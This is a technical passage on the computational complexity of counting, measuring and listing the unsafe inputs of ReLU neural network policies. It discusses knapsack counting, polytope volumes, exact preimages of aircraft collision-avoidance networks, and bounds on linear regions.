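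If the bands change the volume by at most an eighth of 2⁻ⁿ, any estimate within a quarter of 2⁻ⁿ of the true volume still rounds to the right count, so producing such an estimate is also #P-hard. For 64 inputs, the permitted absolute error is about 10⁻²⁰. An engineer might be satisfied with an error of one percentage point, and this proof gives no reason to think that such an estimate is hard to produce.

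### An exact counting algorithm

The same paper by Marzari and colleagues gives an algorithm that computes the exact count, using any sound and complete decision verifier as a subroutine. The algorithm starts with the whole domain as a single box and calls the verifier to look for an unsafe point. If there is none, the box adds nothing to the count. Otherwise, it calls the verifier again, with the property reversed, to look for a safe point. If there is none, the box adds all its points to the count. If the box contains both safe and unsafe points, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the procedure on each half. Marzari and colleagues used this algorithm to find that 8,951 of the 10,201 points in their running example are unsafe.

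On a grid, the procedure always ends, at the latest when each box contains a single point. Without a grid it can run forever, although Marzari and colleagues write that it would not need one if the verifier could handle continuous inputs. For the toy policy with output |x1 − x2|, it gets arbitrarily close to the true violation rate of 1/4 but never finishes. The unsafe set consists of two triangles with slanted edges, and no finite collection of upright boxes fills a triangle exactly. After ten rounds of halving both sides, the slanted edges still run through 1,024 small squares, which together cover about 0.1 per cent of the domain.

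Much of the computation is also due to the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, because a box stays unsettled as long as the boundary passes through it. With two inputs, the boundary is usually a curve and crosses roughly 100 boxes of side 0.01. With five inputs, it is a four-dimensional surface that can cross about 100⁴ (a hundred million) boxes of that size.

In the experiments, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes on a desktop PC for each of three randomly generated networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs. It did not finish within 24 hours for any of the networks with five or ten inputs or any of the ACAS Xu networks. A decision verifier found a violation in each of three ACAS Xu networks in about eight seconds.

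Even with two inputs, the algorithm is a worse choice than checking every grid point. At a step of 0.001, which Marzari and colleagues recommend as a balance between time and accuracy, the grid has about a million points, and a computer can run such a small network on all of them in seconds. With five inputs, the grid has about 10¹⁵ points, which is too many to check, but the algorithm also ran out of time at that size.

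### Later speed-ups

By the end of 2023, exact counts were possible for some of these networks. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) presents a tool called ProVe_SLR. The tool computes a lower and an upper bound on the output for each box, rather than running a full decision verifier, and settles the box if both bounds lie on the same side of the safety limit. To keep the bounds tight, it carries them through the layers as linear functions of the inputs. It also splits the domain level by level and processes all the boxes of a level in parallel on a graphics processor.

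| Network | Inputs | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4_3 | 5 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| ACAS Xu 4_9 | 5 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| ACAS Xu 5_8 | 5 | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min |
| Robot navigation 1 | 9 | 27.98% | 3 h 46 min |
| Robot navigation 2 | 9 | 20.88% | 4 h 20 min |
| Robot navigation 3 | 9 | 25.62% | 3 h 12 min |
| Robot navigation, larger | 13 | 22.13% | 5 h 41 min |

A version without the tighter bounds and the parallel processing reached the 24-hour limit on all seven, so the speed-up is known only to be at least a factor of two to seven. These rates are also exact only down to the smallest box the tool considers, for the same reason as in the toy example.

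The number of inputs is a poor guide to running time. The network with 13 inputs took less time than two of the three aircraft networks, which have only five. The aircraft networks have six hidden layers, while the robot networks have two. Bounds usually get looser with each layer, so the tool has to split more often.

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli attribute the remaining computation time to having to settle every branch of the search tree. For a network with five inputs and 12 splits per input, they estimate about 28 hours to check 5 × 2¹² boxes at 5 seconds each. If each split halves every box along that input, a full tree would have 2⁶⁰ leaves, about 10¹⁸, so the estimate is far too low. Exact counting is feasible only when the tool can settle most of the domain in large boxes.

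The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues does not need to finish, because it reports bounds on the violation rate at every stage. The bounds start at 0 and 100 per cent. In each round, the algorithm takes the unsettled boxes with the largest probability and bounds the network's output on them. It raises the lower bound for boxes it proves unsafe, reduces the upper bound for boxes it proves safe, and splits the rest. The true rate always lies between the two bounds. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true rate, provided that a random input has zero probability of landing exactly on the safety limit.

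Boetius and colleagues report that this is faster than ProVe_SLR on the same ACAS Xu property, even though they used a desktop computer without a graphics processor. However, they took ProVe_SLR's times from its paper instead of running it themselves, and an interval is easier to compute than an exact rate. On a different task, about the robustness of the ACAS Xu networks, their method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool that also gives proved answers.

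They tested the algorithm's limits on income classifiers with one to eight input variables, and it solved seven of the eight instances within an hour. The task was to decide whether a classifier meets a fairness threshold, so the algorithm could stop as soon as its bounds ruled out one answer. Similarly, if a safety requirement is a violation rate below 1 per cent, the verifier can stop once its upper bound falls below that figure, which may happen long before it could give an exact count.

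## A single linear unit: finding is easy, measuring is hard

Counting the unsafe inputs of a single linear unit is #P-complete, even though finding one is trivial. Counting can therefore be hard even when finding is easy. The networks in the counting proofs could not show this because they encode logic formulas, which makes it hard to find even one of their unsafe inputs.

For example, a unit might have four inputs between 0 and 1 and the output 3x1 + 5x2 + 6x3 + 7x4, where an output of at least 11 is unsafe. All the weights are positive, so the output is largest when every input is 1. That maximum is 21, so an unsafe input exists. On any box, meaning a range for each input, the output is largest when inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the bottom. If that maximum is below the threshold, the whole box is safe. Otherwise, the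 box contains an unsafe input. One pass through the weights is therefore enough to decide whether an unsafe input exists.

### Counting the unsafe corners

The 16 corners of the box give the totals 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 21. Eight of them reach 11, so half of the corners are unsafe. (There is a shortcut here: swapping all zeros and ones turns a total t into 21 − t, so exactly one corner of each such pair is unsafe. With a threshold of 14 the shortcut fails, and the count is five.)

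This is the knapsack counting problem, which asks how many selections from a set of items weigh no more than a given capacity. In the example, the inputs with value 0 are the selected items. The output is at least 11 exactly when these items weigh at most 21 − 11 = 10, which is true of eight selections. Replacing x by 1 − x turns a negative weight into a positive one, so every linear unit fits this form. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (Jin, Park and Saha, 2026) describes the problem geometrically, as counting the corners of a cube that lie on one side of a flat cut.

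Each new input doubles the number of corners, because every old corner now appears once with the new input at 0 and once with it at 1. Suppose the new input has weight 4. The copy with the input at 0 is unsafe if the old total was at least 11, and the copy with the input at 1 is unsafe if the old total was at least 7. Eight old corners meet the first condition and 12 meet the second, so 20 of the 32 new corners are unsafe. The old count of 8 isn't enough to work this out, because we also need the number of old corners with a total of at least 7.

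A table of how many corners give each total contains all the counts needed, and if the weights are whole numbers, updating it for each new input takes one addition per entry. For 64 inputs with weights up to 255, the table has at most 16,321 entries, so the exact count takes about a million additions instead of checking 1.8 × 10¹⁹ corners. But if the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every corner has a different total, so the table has as many entries as there are corners. Hard instances of a single unit therefore need weights with many digits. Networks with more units can be hard without such weights, since Sälzer and Lange's hardness result holds even with only three different weights.

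### Why the count is hard

Subtracting one exact count from another gives the number of corners with a particular total. In the example, eight corners total at least 11 and seven total at least 12, so exactly one totals 11 (the corner that selects the weights 5 and 6). Deciding whether any corner gives a chosen total is the Subset Sum problem, which is NP-hard.

To encode a logic formula, one writes it into the digits of the weights. The earlier formula (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3) needs ten inputs:

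| Weights | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10010 and 10001 | x1 true, x1 false |
| 1010 and 1001 | x2 true, x2 false |
| 111 and 100 | x3 true, x3 false |
| 20 and 10 | top up the first clause |
| 2 and 1 | top up the second clause |

The chosen total is 11144. Its first three digits force exactly one choice per variable. The fourth digit counts the true literals of the first clause, and the fifth counts those of the second. No column can add up to more than 6, so the digits never carry. If a clause has one, two or three true literals, there is exactly one way to top its digit up to 4. A false clause can reach at most 3. Six of the 1,024 corners therefore give 11144, one for each satisfying assignment. The number of satisfying assignments is thus the number of corners with a total of at least 11144 minus the number with a total of at least 11145.

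The subtraction is essential because a parsimonious translation from 3-SAT to a single linear unit would imply that P equals NP. Such a translation would turn exactly the unsatisfiable formulas into units with no unsafe corners, and those units are easy to recognise.

### What an instant decision verifier would add

For a linear unit, each verifier call in the exact counting algorithm of Marzari and colleagues takes almost no computation, but the algorithm can need far too many calls. For example, with 63 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 32, a box remains unsettled until the algorithm has fixed 32 inputs at 1 or 32 at 0. The algorithm ends up with about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ boxes, whatever order it splits the inputs in.

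Yet exactly half of the corners are unsafe, by the same symmetry as before, and a table with 64 entries gives the same answer. A different counting method therefore solves the problem at once, while a faster decision verifier would not help. When the weights have many digits, the table is also too long, and #P-completeness implies that no method is fast on all such units unless P equals NP. Counting is therefore hard for reasons beyond the difficulty of finding a first unsafe input.

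### The volume of a cut cube

Volume is no easier to compute. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that computing the volume of a region with flat faces is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix of zeros and ones, the permanent is the number of ways to give every candidate a suitable job, the #P-complete count mentioned earlier. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, also credits them with proving that computing the volume is #P-hard even for a cube with a single flat cut, which is the shape of one linear unit's unsafe set.

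A formula for this volume shows how it depends on the corners. Let the weights a1, …, an be positive whole numbers, and let V(b) be the volume of the part of the cube where the weighted sum is at most b. If the inputs had no upper limit, this part would be a pyramid of volume bⁿ / (n! a1⋯an). The piece where x1 exceeds 1 is a smaller pyramid of the same shape, with b − a1 in place of b. Subtracting one such piece for every input removes some points twice, so the overlaps have to go back in, and so on. The result is

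V(b) = (1 / (n! a1⋯an)) × Σ (−1)^|v| (b − a·v)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over all corners v whose total a·v is at most b, and |v| is the number of ones in v. In the example, swapping every x for 1 − x turns the unsafe volume into V(10), which is

(10⁴ − 7⁴ − 5⁴ − 4⁴ − 3⁴ + 2⁴ + 1⁴) / 15,120 ≈ 0.440.

So 44 per cent of the cube is unsafe, compared with 50 per cent of its corners.

Exact volumes can also be used to count the corners with a particular total. Between two neighbouring whole numbers, V(b) is a polynomial of degree at most n, so n + 1 exact values determine it. Multiplying its coefficient of bⁿ by n! a1⋯an gives a difference between two counts of corners with totals below b: the number with an even number of ones minus the number with an odd number of ones. In the example, this difference is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 for b between 10 and 11, and rises to 1 for b between 11 and 12 because one corner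 has the total 11.

Corners with the same total could cancel if some had an even number of ones and others an odd number. The formula's encoding avoids this if each top-up weight gets a partner and an extra digit that ensures exactly one of the two is chosen. Every solution then has the same number of ones, so exact volumes give the number of satisfying assignments.

Unlike the construction with steep ramps, this argument works for one step of the simplest recurrent policy. With the observation fixed, one unit can compute a weighted sum of the incoming hidden state, and the output can copy that unit. Measuring the unsafe part of a box of hidden states exactly is then #P-hard if every state in the box is allowed. The argument does not depend on the ReLU. If σ is the logistic function, for instance, its value is at least 1/2 exactly when its input is at least 0, so the threshold can move into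 the bias.

### Volumes that are too long to write down

For a cube with one cut and a whole-number threshold, the formula gives the volume as a fraction whose denominator is at most n! a1⋯an, which has only polynomially many digits. For regions with many faces in general, no polynomial in the length of the description bounds the number of digits in the denominator, which answers a question Dyer and Frieze had left open.

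Given a list of linear inequalities, a network with one hidden layer can use one ReLU per inequality to measure how far an input violates it, then add up the results. Its output is 0 exactly on the region that the inequalities define. If 0 is the unsafe output, the network's exact violation rate can also be too long to write down in polynomial time.

The exact volume can be a fraction too long to print, which is a second reason to call the volume question #P-hard rather than #P-complete. The first is that problems in #P have whole-number answers. *Volume*, an entry in an online list of problems about polytopes (regions with flat faces), describes the general problem as #P-hard "and #P-easy as well", meaning that a program with a #P oracle could solve it in polynomial time. That can be true for a volume to a chosen number of digits, but not for such a fraction.

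### Approximate counts

Estimating a knapsack count to within 1 per cent is much easier than computing it exactly. Martin Dyer's 2003 algorithm keeps the table small by rounding the weights. In a simplified form, with n items and capacity T, the algorithm divides each weight by T/n² and rounds down. The table then needs only n² + 1 entries (4,097 for 64 items), however many digits the weights have.

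Rounding down keeps every selection that fits, but it can also admit some that are slightly too heavy. Removing the heaviest item from an overweight selection always makes it fit, and at most n overweight selections become the same fitting one this way. So at least one in n + 1 of the selections in the table fits. The algorithm draws random selections from the table, checks them against the original weights, and multiplies the table's count by the share of draws that fit.

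Deterministic methods followed in 2010. As the capacity grows, the count rises from 1 to at most 2ⁿ. For 64 items, it can grow by 1 per cent only about 4,500 times, so these methods replace the full table with a short list of the capacities at which this happens. The fastest deterministic algorithm so far, by Jin and colleagues, takes about n^2.4/ε^1.4 steps for a relative error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Subquadratic Time* (2024) presents a randomised algorithm that takes about n^1.5/ε² steps.

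These methods also work for volume, because the fraction of points below the cut on a fine enough grid is close to the volume below it. Gunluk uses this in a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the volume of a cube with one cut, or with any fixed number of cuts whose weights are all non-negative.

### Why convexity helps

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan (1991), in *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies*, showed that a randomised algorithm can approximate the volume of any convex region in polynomial time, using only a test of whether a given point lies inside. Earlier proofs had shown that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm limited to such a test can guarantee an estimate within even a polynomial factor.

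The algorithm starts from a ball that contains the region and shrinks it in stages until only the region is left. At each stage it estimates what fraction of the current body lies in the next one. Multiplying the volume of the ball by all these fractions gives the volume of the region. The algorithm estimates each fraction from random points in the current body, which it generates by a random walk over a grid of tiny cubes. At each step the walk stays where it is with probability at least 1/2, and otherwise moves to a neighbouring cube that touches the body.

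Convexity guarantees that each body fills at least a quarter of the one before, so a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate the fraction. It also rules out bottlenecks, because any surface that divides a convex body into two large parts must itself be large. The walk therefore cannot get stuck in one part for long. In a dumbbell, which is not convex, a walk could spend a very long time at one end before finding the narrow bar to the other.

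The original algorithm's running time grew roughly as n²³, which made it too slow to use in practice. Later algorithms reduced this to about n³ for bodies that are not too elongated.

Counting corners can be hard even when the unsafe set is convex. Suppose a network uses two ReLUs to compute |a·x|, with weights of either sign, and its output is unsafe when it is at most b. The unsafe set is a slab between two parallel cuts, which is convex, so its volume is easy to approximate. But Gunluk shows that deciding whether the slab contains any corner other than the origin is NP-hard. It is therefore also hard to tell one unsafe corner from two or more, or to approximate the count with a relative error below 100 per cent. Knapsack counts avoid this problem because removing an item never makes a selection too heavy, whereas in a slab it can push the total below the lower limit.

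The unsafe set of a ReLU network is usually not convex. In the toy policy with output |h1 − h2|, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unsafe, but the point halfway between them is safe. A random walk that starts in one of the two unsafe triangles never reaches the other. Within each linear region the unsafe part is convex, so one could estimate each part separately and add the results, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

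The toy's safe set happens to be convex, so one could estimate its volume, 3/4, and subtract it from 1 to get the unsafe share. This works when the unsafe share is large. If only one state in ten thousand is unsafe, a 1 per cent error in the safe share makes the estimate useless for measuring the unsafe share.

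## Listing every unsafe region: exact preimages of aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The unsafe regions of a ReLU network can be listed exactly as finitely many polytopes if the unsafe outputs also form a polytope or a union of several, as they do for properties like "forward has the highest score". This follows from the on/off argument that put the decision question in NP. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the inputs that lead to a given polytope of outputs are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. Each pattern therefore contributes at most one polytope for each polytope of unsafe outputs, and n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) describes this as an old result.

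### Working backwards through the layers

Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compute this list by working backwards from the outputs to the inputs. At each layer, they find every value that leads to an unsafe output.

A linear layer turns x into Wx + a. If its output y must satisfy Ay ≤ b, its input must satisfy AWx ≤ b − Aa, so the preimage of one polytope is one polytope. For a ReLU layer with input z and output y, the method writes down a separate polytope for every on/off pattern of the units. Its inequalities are z_i ≥ 0 for each unit that is on, z_i ≤ 0 for each unit that is off, and the old conditions Ay ≤ b with y_i = z_i for the units that are on and y_i = 0 for the others. A layer of n units can turn one polytope into 2ⁿ. The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, so the method can treat each polytope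 separately in the next layer back.

In the toy network, the two weighted sums are z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1, and the output is ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). Count an output of at least 1/2 as unsafe. The ReLU layer has four patterns:

- Both units on: z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 and z1 + z2 ≥ 1/2.
- Only the first on: z1 ≥ 1/2 and z2 ≤ 0.
- Only the second on: z2 ≥ 1/2 and z1 ≤ 0.
- Both off: the output is 0, so this piece is empty.

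When the backward method goes back through the first linear layer, the second and third pieces become the two triangles from before. The first piece disappears because z1 + z2 is always zero and cannot reach 1/2. That piece is a valid region of the hidden layer, but no input maps to it. The method can detect this only when it reaches the inputs, so in a deep network it may carry many unreachable pieces back through several layers first.

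The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists this as the only method for finding unsafe regions that is both sound (never wrong) and complete (always able to finish). Its table omits others, including one for any feedforward network with piecewise linear activations, presented in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Nancy, Maillet and Barbier, 2022).

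### Why an aircraft system might need the whole list

Matoba and Fleuret studied a system that warns a pilot about another aircraft. Its state consists of two distances and the angle between the aircraft, and it gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. They asked whether following the advisories over a whole encounter could end in a near-collision. Checking each decision separately cannot answer this, because each advisory changes the states that come next.

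An earlier method, by Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, divides the state space into cells and uses a verifier to find which advisories the network can give in each cell. It then marks every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeats. If a cell lies across the boundary between two advisories, the method has to treat both as possible, so it marks some unreachable states as reachable. Matoba and Fleuret measured how common such cells are by dividing each of the three dimensions into equal steps and counting the cubes whose corners did not all get the same advisory.

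| Steps per dimension | Share of cubes with mixed corners |
|---|---|
| 40 | 5.1% |
| 80 | 2.5% |
| 120 | 1.7% |
| 160 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 1.0% |

Doubling the number of grid steps along each axis halves the share of cubes with mixed corners, but it multiplies the number of cubes by eight. At 200 steps per axis, about 80,000 of the 8 million cubes have mixed corners. The true number of boundary cubes is higher, since a boundary can cut through a cube without separating its corners. An error of 1 per cent per time step can also grow over an encounter, because a state wrongly marked as reachable leads to further states.

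Exact preimages make cells unnecessary. For each of the five advisories, the program computes the exact set of states in which the network gives that advisory. At each time step, it intersects the reachable states with each set, applies the corresponding motion, and takes the union of the results. This never marks a state as reachable by mistake, provided the program can also represent the motion of the two aircraft exactly.

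Inspecting the exact boundaries can also reveal errors in a network. Matoba and Fleuret describe a highly accurate network from the earlier work that had islands of "strong right" inside a "weak right" region, though the lookup table it was trained to imitate had none. A pilot crossing one would get a strong warning, then a weaker one, then the strong one again while the danger was falling. The islands barely affect an accuracy score, and a plot made from sampled points can miss an island that lies between them.

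Matoba and Fleuret kept the computation feasible largely by shrinking the network. Julian and Kochenderfer had used five layers of 25 ReLUs to match the lookup table on 97 to 98 per cent of states. Matoba and Fleuret got similar accuracy from two layers of 25 by training directly on which advisory is best, instead of on a score for each advisory. Because the problem has left-right symmetry, they could then train the network on only half of the table, and a single layer of 24 ReLUs was enough for 97 per cent. For the published map of advisories, they used 16 ReLUs, with about 96 per cent accuracy, and fixed the angle, which left two inputs. Policy designers can also shrink their networks, but any guarantee then covers the small network and not the larger one it replaces.

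### How long the exact method takes

Matoba and Fleuret give no running times or polytope counts. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the exact method as a baseline for their approximate tool, which took only seconds on the same tasks.

One task was a vertical collision-avoidance system with nine networks, each with a single hidden layer of 21 ReLUs. The other aircraft's climb rate was fixed, which left three inputs to vary. The set of states in which a network advises "clear of conflict" consisted of 131 polytopes on average, and computing it took 6,363 seconds (106 minutes). The other task was a toy parking problem, in which a network with two inputs and 20 ReLUs classifies points by which quarter of a square they lie in. The four exact preimages consisted of 10, 20, 7 and 15 polytopes and took 52 to 53 minutes each.

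Twenty ReLUs have 1,048,576 on/off patterns, and 21 have twice as many. Dividing each of these average times by the number of patterns gives 3.03 milliseconds in both cases. One would expect this if the program checks every pattern, including those that no input produces. At that rate, 30 ReLUs would take about 38 days and 40 would take about a century. Zhang and colleagues report that the method could not handle their controllers with two layers of 64 or 256 ReLUs.

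Yet the preimages can be described briefly. The correct answer to the parking problem is four squares, and the network's four preimages consist of 52 polytopes in total. Every linear region contributes to at least one preimage, so the network has at most 52 linear regions in the square. Nearly all of the million activation patterns that the program apparently checked therefore match no input in the square. The running times reflect this search method more than the difficulty of describing the sets.

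### A small network with a very long list

For other networks the list itself is the problem. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and the function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The tent map T rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Feeding the output back in gives T(T(x)), which has two tents because T(x) passes through every value from 0 to 1 once while rising and once while falling. Each further layer doubles the number of tents, so k layers of two ReLUs each produce 2^(k−1) tents of full height, side by side.

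Suppose an output above 1/2 is unsafe. Each tent exceeds 1/2 on the middle half of its base, so the unsafe set consists of 2^(k−1) separate intervals, each of length 2^(−k). With k = 20, a network of 40 ReLUs has 524,288 unsafe intervals. Gaps separate the intervals, so no choice of polytopes can give a shorter exact list.

Two other questions about this network are easy to answer. An unsafe input exists, since x = 2^(−k) gives an output of exactly 1. The unsafe share of inputs is 1/2 for every k, because there are 2^(k−1) unsafe intervals, each of length 2^(−k).

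The single linear unit was the opposite case. Its unsafe set is a box with one flat cut, so the exact list has one entry, which can be read off the weights, but computing the volume of that one polytope is #P-hard. Solving one task therefore does not solve the other. A fast method for exact volumes would not shorten the tent map's list, and a complete list of polytopes would not make their volumes easy to compute when there are many inputs. The claim that listing unsafe regions is intractable because it contains a counting problem therefore needs care. A list of single grid points does give the count, since one can count its entries. A list of polytopes does not give the volume so directly, and it is often intractable in the worst case just because it is too long.

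The length of a description also depends on its format. Except at the endpoints of the intervals, an input to the 20-layer network is unsafe exactly when the 20th and 21st binary digits of x differ. This one rule describes all 524,288 intervals. A shield that only has to test whether the current input is unsafe doesn't need the list, because it can run the network.

Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage is roughly as easy as a single verification. This may be true in the worst case, where both problems are exponential in the number of ReLUs, but it does not hold for every network. For the tent map, one well-chosen input is enough to complete the verification, while the preimage has half a million pieces.

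### How many regions a network can have

The number of linear regions limits the length of the list. In one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between on and off along a flat cut through the input space. With two inputs the cuts are lines. The n-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so it passes through at most n existing regions and splits each of them in two. Adding up gives at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For d inputs, the same argument gives

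C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. For 50 units and 5 inputs this is 2,369,936, compared with about 10¹⁵ on/off patterns. Within each region the next layer's units are again linear functions of the inputs, so they can cut it into as many pieces again, and the bounds multiply. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six layers of 50, which gives 1.8 × 10³⁸.

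| Network | Inputs that vary | Hidden layers | On/off patterns | Bound on regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory map of Matoba and Fleuret | 2 | 1 of 16 | 65,536 | 137 |
| Vertical avoidance | 3 | 1 of 21 | 2.1 million | 1,562 |
| Cartpole controller | 4 | 2 of 64 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4.6 × 10¹¹ |
| ACAS Xu, three inputs fixed | 2 | 6 of 50 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 of 50 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |

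(The cartpole controller, which balances a pole on a moving cart, is one of those that defeated the exact method.)

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, with an exponent of at most the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues overstate this growth when they explain the failure of exact methods by saying that the number of regions grows exponentially, which is true of the number of patterns.

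A program can save time by visiting only regions that exist. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2021) starts from one region and moves on to its neighbours until it has visited them all. For the vertical avoidance networks, it visits at most 1,562 regions with at most 21 sides each, or about 33,000 sides to check. At 3 milliseconds per check, that takes under two minutes instead of an hour and three quarters.

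Trained networks also have far fewer regions than the bounds for deep networks allow. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed in 2019 that a randomly initialised network has, on average, at most roughly as many regions as its number of neurons raised to the power of its number of inputs, regardless of its number of layers. In their experiments, the number of regions stayed near this level during training. Tent maps are possible, but ordinary training does not seem to produce them. For ACAS Xu the estimate is 300⁵, or 2.4 × 10¹², which is 26 orders of magnitude below the bound. That is still too many regions to list in practice, since checking them all at 3 milliseconds each would take about 230 years on a single processor.

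With three of the five inputs fixed, the estimate falls to 300², or 90,000, and the same check takes minutes. This is consistent with *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), whose tool quickly computes the exact decision boundaries of an ACAS Xu network on a two-dimensional slice of its input space. The network has 300 ReLUs, and the pattern-by-pattern method would take a century with only 40. But the result holds only for inputs on that slice, and no finite number of slices covers all five dimensions.

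### Predicting the length of the list

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that predicting how many regions an enumeration will have to visit is itself a hard counting problem. They found six definitions of a linear region in use, which do not always agree. For instance, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so the function has a single linear piece. But the network has three on/off patterns, two that each fill an interval and one that occurs only at x = 0. An enumeration by patterns would return two polytopes where one is enough.

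For networks with one hidden layer, counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof builds a network whose regions are exactly the pieces formed by dividing the space with a set of flat cuts, and counting those pieces was already known to be #P-complete. But it is easy to check whether such a network has more than one region. The program groups the units that share a cut and checks whether their kinks cancel, as they do in the example.

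With two hidden layers, even that becomes NP-complete under the four definitions that depend on the function rather than the patterns. The first layer works much like the network in the repaired NP-hardness proof, whose output is highest at the satisfying corners. One more ReLU cuts off everything except the peaks, leaving a small bump at each satisfying corner and zero everywhere else. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the function is therefore zero everywhere.

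A third hidden layer gives all the bumps the same shape, and each bump has 2ⁿ regions for n variables. A formula with N satisfying assignments then produces 1 + 2ⁿN regions. The earlier two-clause formula, with three variables and six satisfying assignments, would give 1 + 8 × 6 = 49 regions. Since the count is 1 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least 2ⁿ + 1 for any other, even a very crude estimate of the count would decide satisfiability. In general, nobody can guarantee a quick forecast of how long an exact enumeration will run. In practice, one can start the enumeration and monitor its progress, or use a formula like Hanin and Rolnick's, which has no guarantee for any particular network.

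### What a small number of inputs can and cannot buy

Listing all the regions of a network with one hidden layer takes about n^d steps for d inputs and n ReLUs. With d = 5, doubling the width multiplies the time by 32. Many policies have few inputs, so a method whose running time grows quickly only with the number of inputs would suit them better. If it took 2^d × n² steps, for example, doubling the width would multiply the time by four.

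In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that this hope is almost certainly unfounded. They study the problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive anywhere. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a fixed polynomial, whatever the function f, even for networks with one hidden layer. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis also holds, meaning that 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d. Enumerating all the regions is then essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Producing an exact list is at least as hard as the decision problem, because checking whether the list is empty solves it.

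The usual NP-hardness proofs could not show this because they use one input for each variable in the formula, and so need many inputs. Froese and colleagues instead start from the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph, one from each of k groups, and encode it with a number of inputs that grows only in proportion to k.

The theorem does not rule out efficient enumeration for low-dimensional policies. When the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, enumeration takes polynomial time. With two or three inputs and one hidden layer, the exponent is 2 or 3, so enumeration is practical for networks with hundreds of ReLUs.

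Having few inputs does not make the question easy, though, if the number of layers can grow. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even with a single input. The tent map suggests why this is plausible, since its layers can extract a number's binary digits one by one, and those digits can encode a whole truth assignment. So the inputs and the layers both have to be few, and a deep policy with two sensors can be as hard to analyse as a shallow one with many.

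The bound on regions is less favourable for hidden states, because one step of the simplest recurrent policy has as many ReLUs as the hidden state has entries. So n equals d, and the bound becomes 2^d, the number of on/off patterns. If the matrix W_h is invertible, the weighted sums can take any values, so every pattern occurs for some incoming hidden state, though possibly one outside the box under study. If every pattern occurs inside the box, visiting only the regions that exist saves nothing. A hidden state with 8 entries gives at most 256 regions, which a program can list quickly. One with 20 entries gives up to about a million, and one with 64 gives up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

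### Networks of bits and decision diagrams

In a binarised network, every weight and signal takes one of two values. Its inputs are bits, so its unsafe set is finite, and a binary decision diagram can store that set more compactly than a list. The diagram is a flow chart that reads the input bits in a fixed order, takes one of two branches at each bit, and merges branches that would continue in the same way.

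The halving algorithm of Marzari and colleagues needed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ boxes to settle the unit from the previous section, which has 63 inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 32. A diagram can describe the same unsafe set exactly with far fewer nodes, because each node only records how many ones and how many zeros have been read. The answer is fixed once either count reaches 32, so the diagram only needs nodes for counts from 0 to 31, which makes 32 × 32 = 1,024 nodes. The diagram also makes it easy to count unsafe inputs. Working back from the end, a program computes for each node the share of possible values of the unread inputs that lead to "unsafe", which is the average of the shares at the two nodes that follow it. The share at the first node is one half.

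BDD4BNN, a tool Yedi Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, applies this to whole binarised networks. A unit with weights of +1 and −1 switches on when enough of its inputs agree with the signs of its weights, so the tool treats each unit as a count like the one above. It builds diagrams for parts of the network and combines them.

Combining the diagrams for several units can produce a very large one, because it has to track all the units' counts at once. With 63 inputs, a single count has at most 64 values, but four units can have up to 64⁴ combinations of counts, about 17 million, and ten units can have up to about 10¹⁸. Often far fewer occur, especially if most of the input bits are fixed.

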